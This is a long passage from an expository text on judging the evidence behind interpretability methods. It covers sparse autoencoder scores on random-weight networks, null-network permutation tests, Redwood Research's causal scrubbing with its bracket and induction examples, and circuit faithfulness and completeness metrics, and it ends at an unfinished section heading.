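Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model under study rather than the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so if a high interpretability score were a sign of learned concepts, the SAEs trained on these copies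 should have scored much lower.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models had found that the scores separated trained models from random ones well.

Heap and colleagues ran a further control that helps explain the overlap. They took the trained model and gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the word "nature" no longer had a consistent representation. The interpretability scores dropped almost to chance. In an ordinary random network, "nature" produces similar activations every time, so an SAE can have a feature for it, and "activates on the word *nature*" describes that feature well. The score correctly measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, but it can't show whether the model learned the concept or merely passed along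 the identity of the word.

To separate the two, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that activates on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

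High entropy alone is not enough to show that a feature represents a learned concept, because the control with new random vectors also had consistently high entropy, and its features activated on many tokens for no describable reason. The evidence is better when a feature activates on many different tokens and a description predicts when it activates. Even this is imperfect, since a feature for "any punctuation mark" would qualify without being very abstract.

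Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as proof of learned computation. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs capture more from trained models than from random ones.

Researchers who work on SAEs made much the same point when the first version of the study appeared. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation method and predicted that features from random networks would be much worse on inspection. Another noted that the examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were all single-token features, which are the easiest kind to describe. The same person mentioned a feature that tracks a token's position in the text and said nobody would find one like it in a random network.

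Later work supports the single-token explanation. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features from five models and found that single-token features are concentrated in the first layer. A trained model's later layers should therefore look different from a random network's, if the measure can detect the difference.

Another possible test is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and check whether the same features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 can get high interpretability scores even though their features don't reappear. But many features of trained models don't reappear either. Chanin cites a study in which two training runs on the same data shared only about 30 percent of their features. Reappearing is therefore useful evidence for a feature, but a feature that doesn't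 reappear may still be real.

### Checking a measure against known answers

The most direct test of whether a measure can separate H from S is to use it where the answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They trained four SAE designs on these activations and compared the results with the list.

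In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. Three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth found 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, the same three found almost none, while the fourth found 99.9 percent.

The shortcut explains the results of those three designs, which reconstructed the activations fairly well without most of the true features. Nobody could have learned this from the explained variance. The experiment is weaker evidence of how many features SAEs miss in real models, where features tend to occur together and there is no list of true features to check against. The fourth design's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where the gap between it and its random baselines was about the same as for the other designs.

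Chanin tested the measures themselves by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations, whose true features he knew, and building a perfect SAE from those features. One measure, spurious correlation removal, is meant to show how well an experimenter can remove a bias from a classifier by deleting a few features. At a standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Whether a random baseline matched a trained SAE on this measure or lost to it, the result would therefore be hardly any evidence for or against H.

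Probing was more reliable. Scores from a single feature correlated at 0.48 to 0.70 with how closely an SAE matched the true features it should have learned. But when the classifier could use 16 features on the simplest tasks, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A mediocre SAE can therefore score as high as a much better one. Chanin could not check automated interpretability this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

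### A test against random networks

Interpretability researchers have used similar checks for years. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determine a classifier's answer, can look plausible even when the classifier has randomised weights. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes, in which the experimenter gives each word a random label and checks whether the probe learns these labels about as well as the real ones.

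*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a general statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent in AI is a method that finds an explanation in a network known to contain no relevant mechanism.

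The test has four steps.

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and compute a statistic T that measures how well the resulting explanation fits. For a probe, T could be its accuracy on new examples, and for a circuit, how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour.
2. Build B null networks, which keep the architecture but disrupt the computation that the explanation is about. The simplest way is to give all the weights new random values.
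3. Apply the same method to each null network from scratch, including any search or fitting, and compute T again.
4. Count the null networks whose T is at least as large as the trained network's, and compute

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe reaches 0.82 accuracy on a trained network, and the experimenter builds 20 null networks. If two of them reach 0.82 or more, p = (1 + 2) / 21, or about 0.14, so the result is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. If none does, p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

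The 1 is there because the trained network counts as one of the B + 1 results. If it were no different from the null networks, each of the 21 would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained network would do so by chance one time in 21. The same reasoning holds for any number of null networks, but the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so an experimenter who wants p below 0.01 needs at least 100 null networks.

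The paper applies the test to probes for sentiment in film reviews, using the language model BERT and 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions at any layer. BERT could still represent sentiment despite this result. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so an average over a review probably retains enough information for a probe to detect words like "terrible". A better test would use reviews whose sentiment depends on how the words combine, as in "not terrible at all".

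Another experiment used probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the null networks kept the trained word vectors, called embeddings, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates. This fell to about 38 percent after the random layers but stayed somewhat higher after the trained ones, and by the end of the model the difference was clearly significant. Both explanations are therefore partly true, since much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings and the trained layers added to it or at least preserved it. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have attributed all of that information to the layers.

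The choice of null network therefore determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether training the later layers did. The p-value depends only on how the trained network ranks against the null networks. If the 20 null networks all score between 0.78 and 0.80, a trained network gets p = 0.048 whether it scores 0.81 or 0.99, so a paper should also report the size of the difference.

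### What beating a random network supports

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes correcting for such artefacts as "a low bar". If a trained network clears it, that is good evidence that training gave it something that raises T. A mechanistic explanation claims much more than this, because it says which parts compute which things. Nearly any rival explanation in which the network learned something relevant would also predict a higher T than in a random network. The result is therefore about as probable under the catch-all as under H, and barely changes the odds between them.

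The paper's main concern is that many explanations are non-identifiable, meaning that incompatible explanations pass the same tests equally well. If a network has two pathways that can each produce the right answer, an explanation that names only one of them could easily beat every random network, whichever one it names.

A null network gives a harder test when it keeps more of the trained network. Suppose H is the hypothesis that layer 9 of a model computes whether a "not" reverses the sentiment of a review. The experimenter could randomise only layer 9 and fit a new probe to the output of layer 10. If the new probe does as well as the original, either layer 9 is not needed for this step or another layer can replace it. If it does much worse, H gains some support against explanations that place this computation elsewhere. But randomising layer 9 may also scramble information that the layer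 only passes along, so the experimenter should check whether the new probe can still detect facts about the review unrelated to negation.

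## Causal scrubbing

Randomising layer 9 of a model tests one claim about where one computation happens. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole mechanistic explanation at once. The experimenter scrambles everything in the network that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, then checks whether the behaviour persists.

Unlike a control with random neurons, causal scrubbing can count against the favoured explanation, H. If H is right, the scrambling should not reduce the model's performance, so any reduction measures how much H leaves unexplained.

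### A model, a smaller graph and a mapping

Causal scrubbing starts from a number that describes the behaviour, usually the model's average loss on some dataset. For a single answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is near zero when the model is confident and correct, and very large when it is confident and wrong.

The experimenter then writes the model as a graph, G, whose nodes are computations and whose arrows show which results feed into which, and writes H as a smaller graph, I, whose nodes compute things a person can understand. A mapping links each node of I to a different node of G, and each arrow in I must have a matching arrow in G. According to H, any node of G that the mapping leaves out is irrelevant to the behaviour.

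The mapping specifies which activation represents which feature, but not how the activation encodes it. If a node represents "the first number is greater than 3", its activation could be 7 for yes and −2 for no, or the other way round. Causal scrubbing tests only whether inputs that share the feature are interchangeable at that point in the model.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers and must determine whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Each input also includes the correct answer as a label. The model's nodes A, B and C feed into node D. Under hypothesis H, A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether either comparison is true. H also treats C and the third number as irrelevant.

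H permits two kinds of swap. The first replaces an activation with its value on another input that has the same feature. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both have a first number greater than 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. D's activations can also be swapped, since each input has at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places. B's cannot, because the second number is greater than 3 in only the first input.

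The second kind of swap replaces anything irrelevant with its value on a random input. This applies to C's activation, the second and third numbers that feed into A, and the first and third that feed into B.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many swaps of both kinds as H allows. The following example run uses invented inputs.

1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7, True). Its label is the answer the model should give.
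2. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on whether either number is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4, True).
3. In that input, the first number is greater than 3 and the second is not. So for A, draw an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9, True). For B, draw one whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 5, False). For C, draw any input.
4. Give A the first number, 4, and take its other two numbers from a random input. Give B the second number, 3, and take its other two from another random input.
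5. Compute A and B from these mixtures, then D from A, B and C, and compare the model's answer with "True".

If H is right, A returns yes, B returns no, and the model still answers "True", even though only the label remains from the reference input. But if A actually tests whether the first number is greater than 5, then 8 gives yes and 4 gives no, so D receives two negative results and the scrubbed model wrongly answers "False". The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs.

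*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, includes a proof that this procedure is as random as possible (it has maximum entropy) while still giving each node of I the combinations of values it would receive on ordinary data. This makes the test demanding, but some wrong explanations still pass because the most random set of swaps is not always the most damaging.

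### The share of loss recovered

To turn the scrubbed loss into a score, the team placed it on a scale between two reference points:

share of loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model).

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, so a scrubbed model with the same loss scores 100 percent. L_shuffled is the loss after shuffling the labels, which pairs each of the model's answers with the label of a random input. A scrubbed model with that loss scores 0 percent. The score can be negative or exceed 100 percent.

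The team applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. For example, "(()())" is balanced and "())(" is unbalanced. Earlier work had suggested three claims about how the model classifies them.

- Claim 1: three attention heads pass the important information directly to the output. Two of them check that there are as many opening as closing brackets and that the sequence starts with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
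- Claim 2: the first two heads depend only on the first position in the sequence, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening brackets.
- Claim 3: the third head depends on every position, and on whether the nesting depth is negative there.

The table gives the results alongside the approximate losses. It also includes a constant guess, which ignores the brackets. Since 26 percent of the sequences were balanced, the best constant guess is a 0.26 probability of "balanced" for every sequence, which gives a loss of −0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74, or 0.57.

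| | Loss | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 84% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

A constant guess, which uses no information about the brackets, would score 87 percent. The full explanation scored 72 percent, so its scrubbed model had a higher loss than the constant guess.

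The zero point is so low because the model is very confident. With shuffled labels, an answer is wrong whenever a balanced sequence gets the label of an unbalanced one or the reverse, which happens 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or 38 percent, of the time. A loss of 4.30 therefore implies a loss of about 11 per wrong answer, meaning the model gives the shuffled label a probability of roughly 1 in 70,000. If the model were equally accurate but the loss on each wrong answer were twice as large, L_shuffled would be 8.6 and the same constant guess would score 93 percent.

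Shuffling the labels represents the shortcut explanation that the model's answers are unrelated to its inputs. Nobody believes this of a model that is right 99.99 percent of the time, so beating this baseline is little evidence for H. *Causal scrubbing* defends the baseline in its appendix by arguing that the aim is to explain the model's actual guesses, and that someone who doesn't know how the model works could do no better than treat its answers as unrelated to its inputs. It also warns that the percentage of loss recovered means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

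The comparison with a constant guess is not entirely fair either. The constant guess assigns every sequence the same moderate probability, based on how common balanced sequences are, whereas the scrubbed model makes its mistakes with the original model's confidence, so each one adds a lot to its loss. In terms of accuracy, the scrubbed model for claims 1 and 2 was right about 87 percent of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time. Those claims therefore do capture something about how the model works, even though their loss is hardly better than that of a constant guess. The team later acknowledged that it should have reported the comparison, and suggested that adjusting the scrubbed model's confidence would make it do much better than the constant guess.

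The scores in the table fall as the explanation grows, but that does not mean the explanation got worse. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, each of which is another chance to fail, and the full explanation mixes up to 51 different inputs in a single run. The losses also accumulate. Claims 1 and 2 together fall 12 points short of 100, claims 1 and 3 fall 16 short, and all three fall 28 short. A detailed explanation that scores 72 percent may deserve more credit than a vague one that scores 93, because it had more ways to fail, though the score doesn't indicate how much more credit it deserves.

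### Revising a hypothesis until its score rises

The second application was to induction, the ability of a language model to continue a pattern it has already seen. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, induction leads the model to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Researchers at Anthropic had traced this ability to particular attention heads and found that removing them made models worse at learning from earlier text.

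An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and copies a value from wherever they match. In the simple account of induction, the query is the current token, "Harry". The key at "Potter" is the token before it, also "Harry", which a first-layer head has copied there. The query and key match, so the induction head copies the value, "Potter". Redwood tested this account on a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs, using web text chosen so that induction would often help. The simple account recovered 35 percent of the loss.

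The team then made three changes:

- The head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.
- The query and the value could also depend on what the first layer had computed from the token at their own position.
- Three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token got special treatment. Only the output they would have produced by attending to the current position alone counted as important.

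The revised hypothesis recovered 86 percent. The 51-point increase is good evidence against the simple account, since pathways it treated as irrelevant evidently matter. Removing the heads could not have revealed this, because the model needs them under both accounts.

It is less clear how much the 86 percent supports the revised account, because a researcher can always raise the score by claiming less. At the extreme, the hypothesis that the whole model matters permits no damaging swaps and scores 100 percent. The revised account takes a small step in that direction by allowing the query and the value to depend on more of the first layer. If the model had not used those pathways, allowing them would have made little difference, so the rise in the score shows that they carry something useful, though not what they carry.

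Searching weakens the evidence here, as it does with groups of neurons. Suppose an essentially correct hypothesis has a 0.8 probability of scoring at least 85 percent, and a wrong one has a 0.1 probability. Reaching 85 percent on the first attempt then gives a Bayes factor of 8. If the researcher makes ten independent attempts and reports the best, the probabilities rise to almost 1 and about 0.65, and the Bayes factor falls to about 1.5.

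These numbers are invented, and Redwood based each revision on how the heads seemed to behave rather than guessing at random. The final account also differs from the first in ways that other experiments could check. But a score used to guide the revisions can't also be an independent test of the result. A better test would be to fix the revised hypothesis and score it on a new model of the same type, or on a different kind of text. Another would be to give the simple account the same amount of extra freedom in randomly chosen places and see how far its score rises.

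### Wrong explanations that can pass

A wrong hypothesis can also reach a high score at the first attempt, for example when two features go together in the data and the hypothesis names the wrong one. In the example with three numbers, suppose that every first number in the dataset is 1, 2, 8 or 9. "Greater than 3" and "greater than 5" then divide the inputs identically and permit the same swaps. The algorithm never gives A a 4, the input that exposed the mistake before. The Bayes factor between the two explanations on that dataset is therefore 1, however many runs the experimenter makes.

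Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated cause a milder version of the problem. The first version of claim 1 about the bracket model left out the check for an opening bracket at the start, and recovered 88 percent. Adding the check raised this to 93 percent. The team already had reasons to look for the check, but they could not have told from the 88 percent score that anything was missing. Claims 1 and 2 together also scored 88 percent, with the right feature and a more detailed account.

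The dataset limits the test in another way. If only one text in the dataset has a certain first name in three particular positions, and H is about texts of that kind, the algorithm has nothing to swap it with, so a claim about that text can't fail the test.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish explanations that have the same input-output behaviour at every node. For example, a researcher could explain the whole bracket model with a single node that computes whether the sequence is balanced. This explanation scores 100 percent whether the researcher believes the model scans left to right or right to left, because the answer is the same either way. To test the direction, the researcher has to add nodes for the intermediate results and map them to parts of the model. The two explanations would then permit different swaps, because the nesting depth partway through a sequence depends on where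 the scan began.

A more troubling version arises because the method lets researchers redraw the model's graph as long as the new graph gives the same result on every input. Chan and colleagues point out in the appendix that researchers could then replace the model with a lookup table. If the model performs perfectly, its loss is always zero, so they could even replace the model and its loss together with a constant zero. No swap could then change the loss, so any explanation would pass. Nobody would do this deliberately, but Chan and colleagues call the freedom to redraw the graph one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. Researchers have to judge for themselves whether a redrawn graph still describes the model's mechanism.

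The next blind spot involves parts of the model that work against the behaviour. A model may have a rule of thumb that usually helps, and other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. GPT-2 small, for example, has attention heads that make the correct name less likely when the model works out which of two people a sentence refers to. On examples where the rule does apply, suppressing components only reduce performance. If an explanation omits them, the experimenter can scramble them, which improves performance and can hide a failure elsewhere.

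Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 and shuffling the labels raises it to 5.0. An explanation leaves out a helpful component, and scrambling that component raises the loss by 0.4. It also leaves out some suppressing heads, and scrambling those lowers the loss by 0.4. The scrubbed loss is then 1.0 and the score is 100 percent, even though the explanation is missing two parts of the mechanism.

Errors can also cancel between inputs, because the score compares average losses. If scrubbing lowers the loss by 0.5 on half of the inputs and raises it by 0.5 on the other half, the score is again 100 percent. Comparing the two models' answers on each input would reveal this. *Causal scrubbing* argues in an appendix against requiring a full match, since some of a model's behaviour is noise that an explanation of why it performs well shouldn't have to account for. This is reasonable if H is only about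 average performance, but if H is also about how the model reaches its answers, the comparison on each input is worth reporting too.

Scrubbing can also improve a model by breaking up correlated errors. If X and Y are two terms that the model adds together, then

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

Taking X and Y from different inputs removes the covariance term from the variance of X + Y. If each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the variance of the sum falls from 3.6 to 2. When variation in the sum is harmful interference, the scrubbed model does better, and an explanation that ignores the correlation looks more accurate than it is.

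This happened with the bracket model. Its third head responds to any sign of imbalance, so if the experimenter takes its information about each of up to 40 positions from a different sequence, a single misleading sign can change the answer to "unbalanced". An early version of claims 1 and 3 recovered 77 percent. The team then made the hypothesis more specific by splitting the information at each position into several terms and drawing each term from a separate sequence. That should have made the test harder, but the score rose to 84 percent because mixing the terms diluted the misleading signs. The team concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

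In another experiment, the team corrected the account of how the model measures the proportion of opening brackets. The early version assumed that an attention head attends only to later positions, but the head also attends a little to earlier ones. This correction made the explanation more accurate, and it too raised the score from 77 to 84 percent. A researcher who accepted any change that raised the score would have accepted both the correction and the artefact.

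### An adversary who adds what was left out

Redwood Research proposes to deal with the last two problems by bringing in an adversary. H implies that whatever it leaves out is irrelevant to the behaviour. Putting some of it back should therefore make no difference. The adversary may add any further detail to the hypothesis, and tries to find the addition that changes the scrubbed model's behaviour most. If the aim is to lower the score, the result is

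adversarial score = the lowest share of loss recovered by H plus A, over all additions A that the adversary can find.

In the invented case above, the adversary would add the suppressing heads to the hypothesis. The researcher could no longer scramble them, so the loss would rise from 1.0 to 1.4 and the score would drop from 100 percent to 90 percent, which is (5.0 − 1.4) / 4.0. The researcher would then have to find the missing helpful component to raise the score again. In the bracket model, the adversary would require all the terms at a position to come from the same sequence. The hypothesis permits this because it is one of the possible draws, and the score would return to 77 percent.

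An adversary of this kind searches the catch-all, C, for definite rivals. Its failure to find one supports H only if it would probably have found a real omission, as with other searches for rivals. Researchers could check this by deleting known components from the explanation of a well-understood model.

The adversary can't help with features that coincide perfectly in the data, because only new data can make them permit different swaps. It also doesn't fix the zero point. Searching over possible additions could take a lot of computation, since even ordinary scrubbing can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. The team thought an adversarial process was fairly likely to solve the problems it was meant for, but the main scores come from ordinary scrubbing, so they may be too high.

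### What the researchers later concluded

A few months after publication, a member of the team wrote in the comments that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. If an explanation had scored 95 percent, it would have been tempting to call it basically correct. The commenter didn't know whether explanations with the scores they had were good enough for practical use or so incomplete that they were useless.

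The same comment suggests using the score to *find* explanations and judging them by something else, such as whether they help people construct inputs that fool the model or tell apart two mechanisms it might be using. This would address much of the worry about revision, because the score that guided the search would no longer be the final test. It would also help readers interpret a low score. If an explanation recovers 72 percent of the loss but correctly predicts which bracket sequences the model gets wrong, it captures something important.

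Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, went further in a later review. He still considered the score the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers, but saw the project's main contribution as negative. It had shown that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described, and had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He suspected that few others adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad, and he thought it does so because they are bad. He also thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that interpretability research would not produce one. He recommended judging work on a model's internals by how well that work performs useful tasks.

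If Shlegeris is right, C should have a high prior probability whenever H is a short explanation of something a large model does. The failure of one shortcut would then give H little support. The team examined only a few behaviours in detail, so his evidence is limited, but it is directly relevant because it comes from testing what explanations leave out.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who also helped develop the method, give a reason to expect the problem to be general. Biologists can describe a cell in terms of proteins because the parts of a protein are physically attached, and so affect each other far more than they affect anything else. The activations in a neural network may not form separate clumps like this, in which case any description simpler than the network's own arithmetic would lose a lot. Greenblatt allows that training might still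 produce useful structure, so this argument for pessimism isn't conclusive. The two also recall a project on detecting hidden triggers in models, where they began with complicated methods partly inspired by causal scrubbing and found that simple baselines did better.

A reply to Shlegeris's review pointed out that causal scrubbing had worked on many toy models. The respondent had used it to check an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), and the explanation had held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Faithful explanations therefore seem possible, at least for small networks trained on a single well-defined task.

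Nanda and Lieberum had already run a successful control in their work on modular arithmetic. They proposed that their network represents numbers as waves of a few particular frequencies. Zeroing those frequencies greatly increased the loss, while zeroing random other ones had no effect. Ablation had also supported the standard account of induction heads, but the simple version of that account later recovered only 35 percent of the loss.

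## Faithfulness scores and rival circuits

The usual test of a circuit is simpler than causal scrubbing. The researcher runs the circuit on the original input, replaces everything outside it, and measures how much of the behaviour remains, which is the circuit's faithfulness. Here H is the claim that this particular circuit produces the behaviour, and a high score supports H only to the extent that rival circuits would have scored lower. Researchers who have looked for rivals that score just as well have usually found many.

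### Faithfulness and completeness

Much of this research uses a single task. GPT-2 small reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". The measure, m, is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the score that Kevin Wang and colleagues used for the circuit they found for this task:

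faithfulness = m(circuit) / m(model) × 100 percent.

If the model's logit difference is 4.0 and the circuit's is 3.6, the circuit is 90 percent faithful. Other studies first subtract the value that remains when they replace everything, much as the share of loss recovered does:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(model) − m(nothing kept)].

If that remaining value is 0.8, the same circuit scores 2.8 / 3.2, or 88 percent. A third option is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's, where lower is better.

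A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 100 percent because components outside it may work against the behaviour, so the percentages are not true shares. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348 percent, which means the circuit favoured its answer far more strongly than the full model did. Another circuit in the same study scored 0.07.

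Faithfulness also misses components that the model uses only as a backup. Wang and colleagues therefore required completeness as well. As Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, this means checking that the circuit still behaves like the model after the experimenter knocks the same parts out of both. For a set of components K inside the circuit,

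incompleteness(K) = | m(circuit without K) − m(model without K) |,

and this should be small for every K. Suppose K is an attention head that supplies the name, and the model has a backup head outside the circuit. Without K, the model's logit difference drops from 4.0 to 3.0, but the circuit's drops from 3.6 to 0.4. The incompleteness is 2.6, even though the circuit was 90 percent faithful. A circuit with 20 components has over a million possible sets K, so researchers can usually test only some of them.

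### Statistical tests of six circuits

A faithfulness score of 90 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests to make this comparison and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that researchers had built by compiling a program, so the true circuits were known. The other four were for continuing a repeated phrase (induction), completing the documentation of a Python function, the John and Mary task, and choosing a later year to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

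Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the model on about half of the examples. It fails if the data show that the true share lies outside 40 to 60 percent.
- Independence: once the experimenter has knocked out the circuit, the rest of the model's performance on an example should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit, meaning every connection between two components, should matter. For comparison, the experimenter adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of its edges.

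| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| John and Mary | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes the first two tests if the data don't reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits pass them. Opposite errors on different examples can also cancel out in the equivalence test, as they can in causal scrubbing.

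The published circuits did much better against random circuits, which the researchers built from complete paths from input to output. The John and Mary circuit and the later-year circuit were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the missing 10 percent will usually include some edges that matter.

The same two circuits failed every strict test. The later-year circuit has more than 230 edges, and Shi and colleagues could remove about half of them without making it less faithful. Because they removed the edges gradually, they produced roughly a hundred smaller circuits that were about as faithful. Nearly all of these would presumably beat the random circuits too.

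In the knockout tests, oddly, replacing the whole model did less damage than replacing either circuit alone. This happened when the replacement values came from a similar prompt (for example, one with 1901 instead of 1973), but not with zero ablation. A likely reason is that replacing everything makes the model answer the other prompt, which it can do well, while replacing only the circuit leaves it with a mixture of signals from two prompts.

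### How the replacement affects the score

Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how the experimenter replaces the rest of the model. They list six choices, including which values to use, whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along certain edges, and whether to do this at every token. The options could combine in up to 384 ways, and each of the seven published studies they reviewed differed from all the others in at least one choice. When Miller and colleagues varied the choices for existing circuits, the scores changed a lot.

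One reason is that the circuit has to supply different information under each type of replacement. Replacement values from sentences like "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit has to supply it as well as the right name.

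Testing a circuit by keeping whole components instead of individual edges can make a poor circuit look nearly perfect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a text. In the largest model, keeping only a core set of edges gave an accuracy of about 0.12. Keeping every output of any component with at least one edge in the core raised the accuracy to about 0.97.

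### Why a worse circuit can score higher

Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes what happens inside it, because the components in the circuit still receive input from outside. Suppose component X adds 4 × max(0, a + n − 3) points to the right answer's score, where a comes from inside the circuit and n from outside, and component Y adds a / 2 points. In the intact model, a and n are both 2, so X adds 4 points and Y adds 1.

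One circuit keeps X, and another of equal size keeps Y. If the replacement value for n is 0.5, a + n − 3 is negative, so X adds nothing even though it has not been ablated. Y still adds 1 point, so the circuit with Y scores higher, although X contributes most in the intact model. Restoring n to 2 would reverse the ranking.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. To find out how often it leads to the wrong choice, they compared pairs of equal-sized circuits for the same task. They used KL divergence to score each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on another 100 prompts, or how often it gave a correct answer for the later-year task. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the second measure.

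The table shows the results for circuits that four automatic methods found in pretrained language models. The figures in brackets are the average loss, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit.

| Discovery method | Misranked with resampling | Misranked with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
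| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |

Most of the errors with resampling are small, since one percentage point corresponds to a single prompt out of 100. Some would also occur without any context distortion, because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 gets the wrong answer, though its KL divergence is only 0.0008. A circuit that gives them 0.80 and 0.20 gets the right answer with a divergence of 0.21. The agreement measure also relies on resampling, so it can't show directly which circuit is closer to the way the model normally works.

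The results with zero ablation are harder to dismiss. Geng and colleagues also compared randomly edited versions of the published later-year circuit. With zero ablation, the score misranked 53.4 percent of the pairs, which is worse than chance, and choosing the wrong circuit lost 25.5 points on average.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the replaced signals to their original values, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking and also did so on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough.

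This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they explain the errors, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse the order of two circuits with similar scores. The natural control is to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If it reversed 90 of 100 such pairs, the 96 would mainly be evidence that the rankings are fragile.

A defender of faithfulness could say that the circuit with X deserves its low score, because X depends on n and the circuit leaves out whatever produces n. Geng and colleagues accept part of this and suggest that future methods test whether the sources of such supporting signals belong in the circuit. But a researcher choosing between the two current circuits by faithfulness would still pick the one without X, even though X is mainly responsible for the behavior.

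### Many explanations with perfect scores

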